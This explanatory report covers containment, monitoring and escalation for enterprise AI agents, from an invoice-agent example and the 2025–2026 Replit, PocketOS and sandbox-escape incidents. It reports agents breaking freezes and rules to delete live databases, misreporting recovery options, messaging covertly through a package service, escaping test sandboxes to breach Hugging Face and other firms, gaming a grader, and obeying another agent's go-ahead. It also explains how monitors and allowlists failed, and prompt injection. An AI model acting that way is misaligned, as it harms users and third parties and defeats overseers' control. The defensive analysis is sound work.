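# Preparing enterprise AI platforms for AGI-level systems: containment, monitoring and escalation

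## What an enterprise agent platform is and what AGI-level capability would change

An enterprise agent platform is the system on which a company registers, runs, limits and observes its AI agents. An agent is an AI model connected to software tools that works through a task in many steps without a human prompt for each one. Anthropic's article *Trustworthy agents in practice* distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by its loop, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Companies now let agents read their data, write code and change records. The platform determines what an agent can access or change, what record is kept of its actions, and who can stop it.

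Current safeguards mostly suit agents that are fast and useful but less capable than the people who check them. Several AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as those people. Preparing for such systems is the responsibility of both the provider, which develops or supplies the model or AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work.

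### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent in accounts payable, the part of its finance department that pays suppliers. A supplier emails a PDF invoice for €4,200. The agent reads it, finds the supplier in the vendor list, compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, books the invoice to an account and releases the payment.

The model reads and chooses each next step. The harness is the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and carries out its actions. For example, when the model requests a vendor lookup, the harness runs it and returns the result. (Anthropic's article uses "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates.) The tools here are the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank interface, and credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that open them. If the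 agent has an agent identity, meaning an account and credentials of its own, the ledger records its payments under that identity instead of under the name of a clerk whose login it borrowed. Logs record what happened, and human approvers decide the cases that the agent may not settle alone.

Microsoft sells a real agent of this kind, though it can do less. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, matches vendors, suggests accounts and prepares drafts, but never posts an invoice without human approval. Microsoft classes creating a vendor and turning a draft into a purchase invoice as high-risk actions, which a person must approve. The agent works under its own user identity, a side panel shows a timeline of its steps, users can stop a task midway, and administrators can switch the agent off for a whole company. The manufacturer's agent can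 also move money, and most of the risk comes from this ability, because a reviewer can fix a wrong draft in a few minutes but a wrong payment may be unrecoverable.

| Part | Role in the invoice agent | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the invoice, chooses the next step | Provider |
| Harness | Carries out steps, applies fixed rules | Provider, with settings the deployer fills in |
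| Tools | Mailbox, accounting system, bank interface | Provider builds many connectors; deployer chooses which to connect |
| Credentials | Open the mailbox, ledger and bank account | Deployer grants and withdraws them |
| Logs | Record prompts, outputs and actions | Both, often different parts |
| Approvers | Approve, refuse or stop | Deployer |

In practice, the division between provider and deployer is less clear. Payables Agent runs on the Azure OpenAI Service, so even the provider's side can involve more than one firm. The customer sees the timeline, but Microsoft stores the prompts and outputs for 20 days, and only its staff can open them, as part of a support request. The customer picks the mailbox and assigns the permission sets that limit what the agent can read and modify. A deployer cannot retrain the model, but it has knowledge that the provider cannot have, such as which suppliers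 tend to bill twice. Anthropic likewise says of its own products that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness, a tool with too many permissions or an exposed environment.

### Containment, monitoring and escalation

Containment means limits, enforced outside the model, on what an agent can reach and change. For the invoice agent, the bank interface might refuse any payment that exceeds €5,000, goes to a payee missing from the vendor list, or takes the day's total above €40,000. An instruction to stay under €5,000 influences the agent's behaviour but can't guarantee it, so the bank interface has to enforce the limit. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction, describing supervising an agent's behaviour and limiting its reach as two separate approaches.

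Monitoring means recording and examining agents' actions to detect unwanted ones. For example, a program that compares each payment with the supplier's history might flag three payments in a week to a firm that bills monthly. Escalation means passing a decision or an alarm to a person or system with authority to approve, refuse or stop the action. An €18,000 invoice goes to the finance manager, and the alert about the three payments goes to whoever can suspend the agent's credentials, at any hour.

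Even strong limits don't make the other controls unnecessary. A €4,200 payment to a known vendor is within the limits whether the invoice is genuine, a duplicate, or for goods that never arrived. Rules tight enough to exclude every bad payment would exclude most good ones. Containment can also make monitoring worse. When Anthropic ran Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, inside a virtual machine, the isolation kept out customers' endpoint security software. Administrators could retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

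Monitoring an agent without limiting its actions may detect a payment only after the money has left, and some attacks leave nothing unusual to detect. In prompt injection, attackers plant instructions in material that an agent processes, such as an invoice. Anthropic observes that once these instructions have led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. Checks that run before an action work better but still miss some cases. The automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, catches roughly 83% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task.

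Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention as prompts multiplied. It cut the prompts by 84% by putting the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area with network access denied by default, and letting it work there largely without interruption. Escalation also depends on containment because an approval step restrains the invoice agent only if the bank interface refuses to pay until the approval arrives.

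### What counts as AGI-level

AGI has no agreed definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers an AI system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. DeepMind's accompanying post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), released the same day, sets a considerably lower bar, describing AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A system might meet the post's definition by doing most desk work as well as an ordinary employee, but to meet the paper's, it would have to equal the best one in a hundred trained accountants and do similarly well in many other fields.

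For a company's planning, an AGI-level system is one that is at least as capable as skilled people at most cognitive tasks. DeepMind's 99th percentile is a stricter threshold, and "superhuman" means clearly better than people. The breadth of the definition probably matters more to a finance department than the exact percentile. An AGI-level agent doing an accounts clerk's job would also have the skills of a good systems administrator, contract lawyer and programmer, which nobody expects of a human clerk and the job may not require.

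Forecasts of when such systems will exist differ by decades. At the early end, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, meaning a runaway process in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and notes that many premises behind such forecasts remain hotly contested. Shah and colleagues called powerful AI plausible by 2030 but said they were very uncertain. The forecasts differ partly because people are dating different events, as Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half. That milestone differs from an agent that equals a good finance team, though the two could arrive close together.

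### Four assumptions in present safeguards

The invoice agent's safeguards depend on some things that nobody wrote into its configuration.

One assumption is that the agent will not find configuration mistakes. Most companies have accounts with wider permissions than their owners need, but this causes little trouble because few employees know what their accounts can do and fewer would try it. Suppose the invoice agent's account can edit vendors' bank details, a permission left over from installation. A payment fails because the details on file are out of date. A limited agent reports the failure. A more capable one may work out that it can correct the details itself and finish the job, bypassing the company's fraud check without any malice. Anthropic writes that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that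 nobody thought to write down, and that its models have left a sandbox to complete a task. Agents at other organisations did the same in summer 2026.

Anthropic also reports that newer models behave better on most of its tests, so a failure may become less likely in any one run even as the damage it could do grows. But the component that failed should worry deployers, because it was an allowlist proxy that Anthropic had written itself. The standard isolation software, which outside attackers had tested for years, was dependable. An egress allowlist names the only network destinations an agent may contact, and files had left a customer's workspace through one of them. For a manufacturer, the equivalent would be the connector its own IT department wrote between the agent and the bank.

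Safeguards also depend on people being able to review the agent's work in time and understand it. Microsoft caps Payables Agent at 100 emails a day. If each carries one invoice and a careful check takes three minutes, review takes five hours a day, which one person can manage. At ten times the volume, it takes fifty hours a day, and the company must hire six or seven reviewers, check only a sample, or approve invoices without properly checking them. Claude Code's Plan Mode saves some review time by having the user approve a whole plan before the agent starts.

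It does less to help people understand what an agent proposes. Dragan and colleagues recall that when DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37 in a game of Go, even experts did not at first realise how good it was. A finance manager reviewing a proposal to reschedule payments to 400 suppliers could be in the same position. She can see that the cash forecast improves, but she may be unable to tell whether the plan is clever, mistaken, or harmful to the company in a way the forecast leaves out. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap in capability between AI systems and their overseers widens, especially at machine scale and speed, and they do not rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems.

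Another assumption, that each agent works alone, is already weak. Anthropic's programming agent hands parts of a task to subagents, other copies of Claude working in parallel, and Anthropic acknowledges that users can no longer follow such work as one thread of actions. This matters in accounts payable, where separation of duties bars the person who adds a supplier from also paying it. The rule works because two employees have separate interests and make different errors. If two agents built on the same model take over these duties, their permissions look correct, but both may misread the same invoice in the same way. If the paying agent also trusts the other agent's output more than an outside document, a planted instruction that deceives the agent adding suppliers has a good chance of getting past the paying agent too. Anthropic expects this last risk to grow.

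Finally, reviewers treat the agent's account of itself as good evidence. The timeline in Payables Agent shows events, such as the arrival of an email or the creation of a draft, alongside the agent's explanations of why it chose a vendor or an account. Software can record the events independently of the model, but the explanations are themselves model output. Current oversight relies on such output more than it may appear to. Anthropic's usage research found that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude's own rate of checking in roughly doubles. This is encouraging about present models, but it also means that much of the extra caution on hard tasks depends on the agent's own judgement of when to be cautious.

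Shah and colleagues describe a case that would defeat this arrangement, in which an AI system gives confident answers that withstand human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong. They present this as an example of a risk, not as something observed in a company, and there is less evidence for this weakness than for the other three. Guarding against it takes little effort, though. Before a large payment, a reviewer can check the warehouse's count of delivered goods and the supplier's contract, neither of which the agent wrote.

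### How long agents work unaided today

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

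A time horizon is the amount of human labour that a model can replace half the time. People often misread it as how long an AI can work independently, but the model usually needs far less time than a person, as METR warned in its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons. The estimates are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March, METR reported in a note on modelling assumptions that fixing one statistical error had lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. The type of task matters too. The November update included work that calls for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

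OpenAI has measured how agents perform on tasks closer to ordinary work, those its own researchers delegate to them. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for tasks worth four to eight. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a model's training and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. These are OpenAI's own estimates about its own staff and products. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise may not be due entirely to better models. It also reports that two thirds of the researchers ran four or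 more agents at once at peak times, which is relevant to the assumption that agents act singly.

The two measurements are hard to reconcile, since one has agents completing tasks that take a person a working week and the other has them succeeding at only about half of tasks that take a morning. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the benchmarks mislead because they favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. He also argues that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His view seems the better guide for a company deciding how much of its finance work to hand over, because that work includes judging whether a supplier's complaint is honest, which is less like a benchmark task than matching an invoice to a purchase order. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents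 now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work which looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

For setting limits, however, the higher numbers matter more, because an unwanted action can do damage even if the agent rarely succeeds at it. If an agent has a 1% chance per run of finding and using a permission it should not have, and the runs are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An accounts-payable agent that handles one invoice per run would reach 100 runs quickly.

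### Why preparation has to come first

A deployer can move to a new model version by changing a setting, and sometimes the provider does it for them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. Models may also be improving faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff who worked inside Anthropic until late October concluded that its models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

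A company's own arrangements change more slowly. To limit the invoice agent to least privilege, meaning only the access its task needs and only while the task lasts, someone must find out which permissions the agent uses, test what breaks without the others, and get the owners of several systems to agree. If nobody kept the agent's prompts and actions from October, a company that discovers odd payments in January cannot reconstruct what the agent did. The company must also hire and train reviewers, because a person who has only ever approved payments may not know how to stop an agent that is making them. Even OpenAI, with far more money and expertise than most deployers, took from January to September to raise the working time it records for safety and alignment by 77%, and growth picked up markedly only after its response to an incident in July.

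Meanwhile, access tends to expand. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that it now routinely grants such access because its developers get more done. A manufacturer will face the same pressure when the €5,000 payment limit starts to seem inconvenient. Each increase may be reasonable given the agent's record so far, but that record comes from earlier, less capable versions.

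Shah and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which the work of reducing a severe risk has to happen before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that create it. This reasoning could be used to justify almost any expense, and money spent on measures that are useful only with a superhuman system may be wasted if AGI is decades away. Narrow permissions, complete logs and a trained person on call are easier to justify because they already protect the company against prompt injection, a misread invoice or a stolen password. Mowshowitz wants plans to hold up whether the decisive developments come in 2027 or take longer. For the invoice agent, that is a reason to begin with work that is useful in either case, starting with a list of everything its credentials can open.

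## The Replit database deletion of July 2025 and the need for reversible actions

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025 its agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told the customer that the data could not be recovered, but he later got it back.

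### The freeze, the deletion and the recovery

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community and events business for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts day by day. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan and called the product the most addictive app he had ever used. On 18 July he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports, then wrote that it had deleted his database.

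By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin later said that the data was real but the application was a demo, though he lost about 100 hours of work.

Lemkin's project instructions required the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. He had also declared a freeze on code and actions. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but The Register mentions that number just after Lemkin describes a database of 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear which rule he was repeating. The agent then saw query results that made the database look empty, and ran a command that wiped it. Its later explanation to Lemkin, that it had panicked, was only more model output.

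When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. On 19 July he found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known the options, and that he would now challenge such a claim. The second seems more likely, because SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin could have checked Replit's public quick-start guide, which The Stack found already described a rollback that covered database changes. A company should write down and test its recovery steps before an incident, because staff will often find it easiest to ask the agent that caused it.

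Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central one on 20 July, writing that the agent had deleted production data and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. He also announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that any would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had tried another freeze that same day, and the agent broke it within seconds of his posting that such freezes were unenforceable.

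### Why the instruction failed

The freeze was text in a prompt, like an instruction to the invoice agent to stay under €5,000, and repeating it did not make it a permission boundary. The model processed it along with the project's history and an alarming-looking query result. Once the harness sent the command, the only remaining check was whether the agent's credentials allowed it, and they did.

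Replit could have enforced the freeze by replacing the agent's credentials with read-only ones until Lemkin lifted it. The agent might still have misread the query, but the database would have rejected the deletion command.

Deleting the database required only write access and a routine development command, and a careless contractor with the same login could have done the same damage. It did not take an exceptionally capable model. According to heise online, Lemkin was apparently using Claude 4 Sonnet instead of the stronger Opus 4 because of cost and performance.

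A stronger model did not prevent a similar deletion nine months later at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. It tried to fix a credentials problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database. Cursor's built-in rules and the project's own rules both prohibited this sort of action. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that founder Jer Crane told his followers both had failed at once.

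In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the agent had used a credential with access to the customer's entire account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. Railway executed the deletion immediately because the request was properly authenticated. The deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for about 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with Crane.

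Another user, Grigorev, lost a production system because a small setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates it was supposed to clean up. Amazon's cloud support helped him recover his data. Fortune (2026) quotes him admitting that he had over-relied on the agent, and that letting it both make and execute changes had removed the checks that should have stopped it. Three publicised cases are weak evidence of how often agents delete live data. They may also make recovery look easier than it is, because a usable copy survived in each one.

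### Keeping a way back

Separating development from production would have most directly prevented Lemkin's loss. Under this arrangement, developers test changes on one database while customers use another, and the agent's credentials give it access only to the development database. Replit had used a single database for preview, testing and live data, and SaaStr admits it had never suspected this. In the first version of the split, developers moved changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

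Replit's current documentation describes stricter controls. The agent can edit the development database but can only read a copy of the production database. When the user publishes a new version, Replit flags any structural changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy, and applies the changes after the user approves them.

That last step can still destroy production data. If the agent renames a column in development and the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the data in the old column. This can happen even though the agent never touches production directly and a person approves the change. Separation also took a long time to reach every customer. Some older apps that users had copied from one another still shared a database until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss. PocketOS did have a staging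 environment, but the credential the agent used there also gave it access to production.

Backups help only if an agent that can delete the data cannot also delete the backups. Crane believed that deleting the volume had deleted its backups too. Abdelwahab says they had only become unavailable in the interface, and that Railway keeps separate offsite disaster backups regardless of the customer's settings. Either way, Crane could not restore the data himself and had to reach someone at Railway who could.

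Restoring even a good backup erases any changes made since it was taken. Suppose the manufacturer backs up its ledger at midnight and the invoice agent corrupts it at four in the afternoon. Restoring the backup removes the agent's errors, but also sixteen hours of correct entries by clerks. It doesn't reverse the payments made that day, so someone has to reconcile the ledger with the bank's records.

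Staged changes and delayed commits let people stop a harmful action before the damage becomes final. With staging, the agent assembles a set of changes that take effect only after someone has seen the differences and deployed them. Railway already offered staging. With a delayed commit, the system accepts the instruction but carries it out later, so that someone can cancel it. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but its API, which programs and agents use, deleted volumes at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for both.

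Delaying a deletion helps only if somebody notices before the delay ends. If an agent schedules a deletion on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before the finance team is back. PocketOS noticed quickly because its product stopped working, but nobody may miss an archive of old contracts for months. The platform should therefore alert a person when an agent schedules a large deletion. It also needs a separate way to restore altered records, because delaying deletions does not recover rows that an agent has overwritten.

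### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if the company can restore the earlier state, for example by discarding an incorrect draft invoice. It is compensable if the company cannot undo it but a second action can make up for it, as when a supplier refunds a duplicate payment. It is irreversible if neither is possible. For example, if an agent emails suppliers' bank details to an outsider, the company can change passwords and warn people, but it cannot undo the disclosure.

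The same operation can belong to different classes depending on the system around it. For the invoice agent, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Class | What the class depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a ledger entry | Reversible | Nobody has yet acted on the draft |
| Deleting a vendor record held for 48 hours | Reversible, then irreversible | Someone cancels in time, or a separate backup exists |
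| Paying a genuine supplier twice | Compensable | The supplier is solvent and cooperative |
| Paying a fraudster | Often irreversible | The bank recalls the money before the fraudster withdraws it |
| Sending bank details to an outsider | Irreversible | Nothing the company can do afterwards |

Compensation often repairs only part of the harm. Masad's refund could return Lemkin's money but not his 100 hours. Even if a supplier repays an invoice, the manufacturer may still have been short of cash in the week it needed to pay wages.

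Sorting actions this way helps a company decide which ones its reviewers should check. The invoice agent can write drafts without approval. Payments within the cap could still wait a few hours so that the manager can cancel them. Sending supplier data outside the company needs prior approval or, better, should be impossible through the agent's connector. These controls will slow some work down, but official guidance on agents also advises putting reversibility before efficiency. A company should review the sorting whenever it connects a new tool, because a draft is no longer harmless once another agent sends it automatically.

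### Agents that keep what they learn

Restoring a database recovers the data but may not reset the agent. This matters little for an agent that starts each task afresh, but agents increasingly store notes, procedures and small programs, often called skills, and reuse them later.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents whose own experience changes what they reuse. It represents the agent at step t as Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ), where the terms are the model's parameters, its memory, its tools and skills, and its workflows. After a task, the system proposes updates and selects one or none to commit, which produces Aₜ₊₁. Files, messages and databases belong to a separate environment, Eₜ. In these terms, an ordinary restore repairs part of the environment but leaves Aₜ₊₁ unchanged, including anything the agent stored while it was making the mistake.

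Suppose the invoice agent again corrects a supplier's outdated bank details to get a failed payment through, this time copying the account number from the invoice. It saves a note to take account numbers from the latest invoice whenever a payment fails. The note was correct for that supplier. A month later, the finance manager spots a forged invoice and blocks the payment. But the agent still has the note, so the next forgery may succeed if the manager is on holiday.

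The note began as a harmless record of something that had worked. Chen and colleagues argue that such records can become unsafe when an agent reuses them more widely than the original circumstances justified. Success on one task is evidence that a record is useful, they argue, but does not authorize its general use. They also warn that tests which measure only whether a system blocked an attack cannot show whether the underlying cause was fixed.

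Deleting the note may not be enough either. By then the agent may have turned it into a skill, and a second agent may have copied the skill. A single forged invoice is enough to prove the danger, but the company can prove it has recovered only by checking every place where the note or something derived from it could be used again. Chen and colleagues coded a pool of 683 papers and found that most of the work they reviewed deals with what agents admit, retrieve and act on, and with local containment. They found little evidence on repairing derived copies or on testing an agent after it has resumed learning. The survey doesn't measure how often companies' agents acquire bad notes, but it suggests that a company that finds one will have few proven methods for removing it.

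Replit offers a partial remedy. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a checkpoint stores the project's files, database contents and conversation, along with the agent's memory of the project, and that a rollback returns the project and conversation to that point. By default, however, a rollback does not restore the database, and restoring the production database is a separate procedure. A user who accepts the defaults after a deletion therefore recovers the earlier code and conversation, but the database remains damaged.

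Rolling back an agent's memory has its own drawbacks. If a bad note is three weeks old, the rollback also discards three weeks of staff corrections. An agent restored to the moment before its mistake has no record of it, so it could well repeat the mistake if given the same task and permissions.

Recording which task produced each note, and which skills or other notes came from it, would let staff remove a note and everything derived from it without erasing everything stored since. Chen and colleagues also separate permission to store something from permission to let it influence a later action. The invoice agent could keep its note as a fact about one past payment, while the payment tool accepts account numbers only from a vendor list that the agent cannot edit. A surviving copy of the note could then cause a failed payment or a confused draft but could not redirect the money.

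## Agents that left their test environments in summer 2026

The agents at Replit and PocketOS damaged their users' data. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that agents under test had entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents ran with fewer safeguards than the companies' commercial products, and some were research systems never meant for release. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often an accounts-payable agent would do the same. They are better evidence about containment, because companies rely on similar limits, such as a closed network or a supplier's assurance that a network is closed.

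### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company had meant to isolate the agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, except that it could install software packages from an internal service, which could go online to fetch them. Agents working on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate. However, agents used the package service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

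OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure the most its models could do on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests how well a model can attack software. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models refused fewer cyber requests than usual and ran without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. OpenAI also wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

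Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that at least 1,200 agents were involved and that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used other people's accounts on four other services.

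The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attacks had no effect on their scores. An invoice agent can also face an impossible task, such as matching an invoice to a delivery note that nobody wrote. If the harness accepts "cannot complete" as a valid result and passes the invoice to a clerk, the agent has less reason to keep searching.

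Some agents read the message board and declined to join. Another reasoned that the attack was unauthorised and waited, then went ahead when a second agent posted "GO". The second agent had no more authority than the first. A company that runs several agents should therefore require approvals to come through a channel that only its approvers can write to. The bank interface in the invoice example should check that channel for the finance manager's approval and ignore any agent's claim that she has approved the payment.

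### Missed warnings and the pauses

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy agent activity took down the package service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service by 8 July and resumed testing. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. By 8 July, the agents had regained access to both the board and the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

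OpenAI treated the outage as a fault in one service, and repairing the service seemed to resolve the problem. It would have been better to find out what the agents had been doing there before restarting. If the manufacturer's invoice agent overloads the vendor database, someone has to restore the database, find out why the agent sent so many queries, and ask whether other teams have seen anything odd.

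Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security team detected and stopped the activity, began to reconstruct it using the company's own open-source models, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Tom's Hardware, the disclosure described an autonomous agent framework that had carried out thousands of actions. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after the agents had turned back to its internal network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day but, Tom's Hardware reports, did not name its models as the source until 21 July.

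According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller discovered in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. The researchers who reviewed his evidence saw no sign that the agents breached the site in this attempt. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that detecting this activity could have prevented the July breach. Nobody can prove that, but OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

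OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is a favourable test, since OpenAI ran it after studying the incident. Still, the monitors already covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents in July. OpenAI did not use them in the tests in which it also removed other safeguards and asked the models to attack software.

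The response slowed OpenAI's research. OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble in its own records. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August, reports that the company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

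OpenAI also changed its alarm procedure. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to continue, which is a good default for other companies. However, the rule alone does not guarantee a quick halt, as OpenAI's delayed stop of a training run in September showed. Half an hour may also be too long for an invoice agent. If the bank executes payments within seconds, the alert should automatically suspend the agent's payment credentials, and the person on call can restore them.

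### One evaluator and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler gives the same count. Six runs is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't apply to office work because these agents had instructions to break into something.

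All three incidents occurred in tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models for security risks. Claude's task was to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Nobody had told Claude which systems were off limits. In one incident, an organisation lost credentials and had several hundred rows of production data exposed. In another, 15 outside systems ran a harmful software package that Claude had published, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third, Claude compromised a company's internet-facing application.

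A fourth incident came to light later. Anthropic explains in a follow-up assessment that its first search missed a set of transcripts, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The first search was fast enough for Anthropic to reach two of the three organisations within days, but its result was provisional, and companies that investigate their own agents should expect to correct their first count.

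Irregular was also testing models for other developers. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that a Meta model breached one company during an Irregular evaluation and that an OpenAI model did something similar. Google disclosed a similar case in September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that, according to Google, its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May and withdrew each time it identified them as real. Google notified the companies. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* states that Google heard from Irregular at the end of July but did not disclose the breaches publicly until The Wall Street Journal contacted it.

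Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had caused no harm. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which security researchers report weaknesses to the affected companies. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty invites researchers to test its systems and sets the terms, and none of these three companies had invited Gemini.

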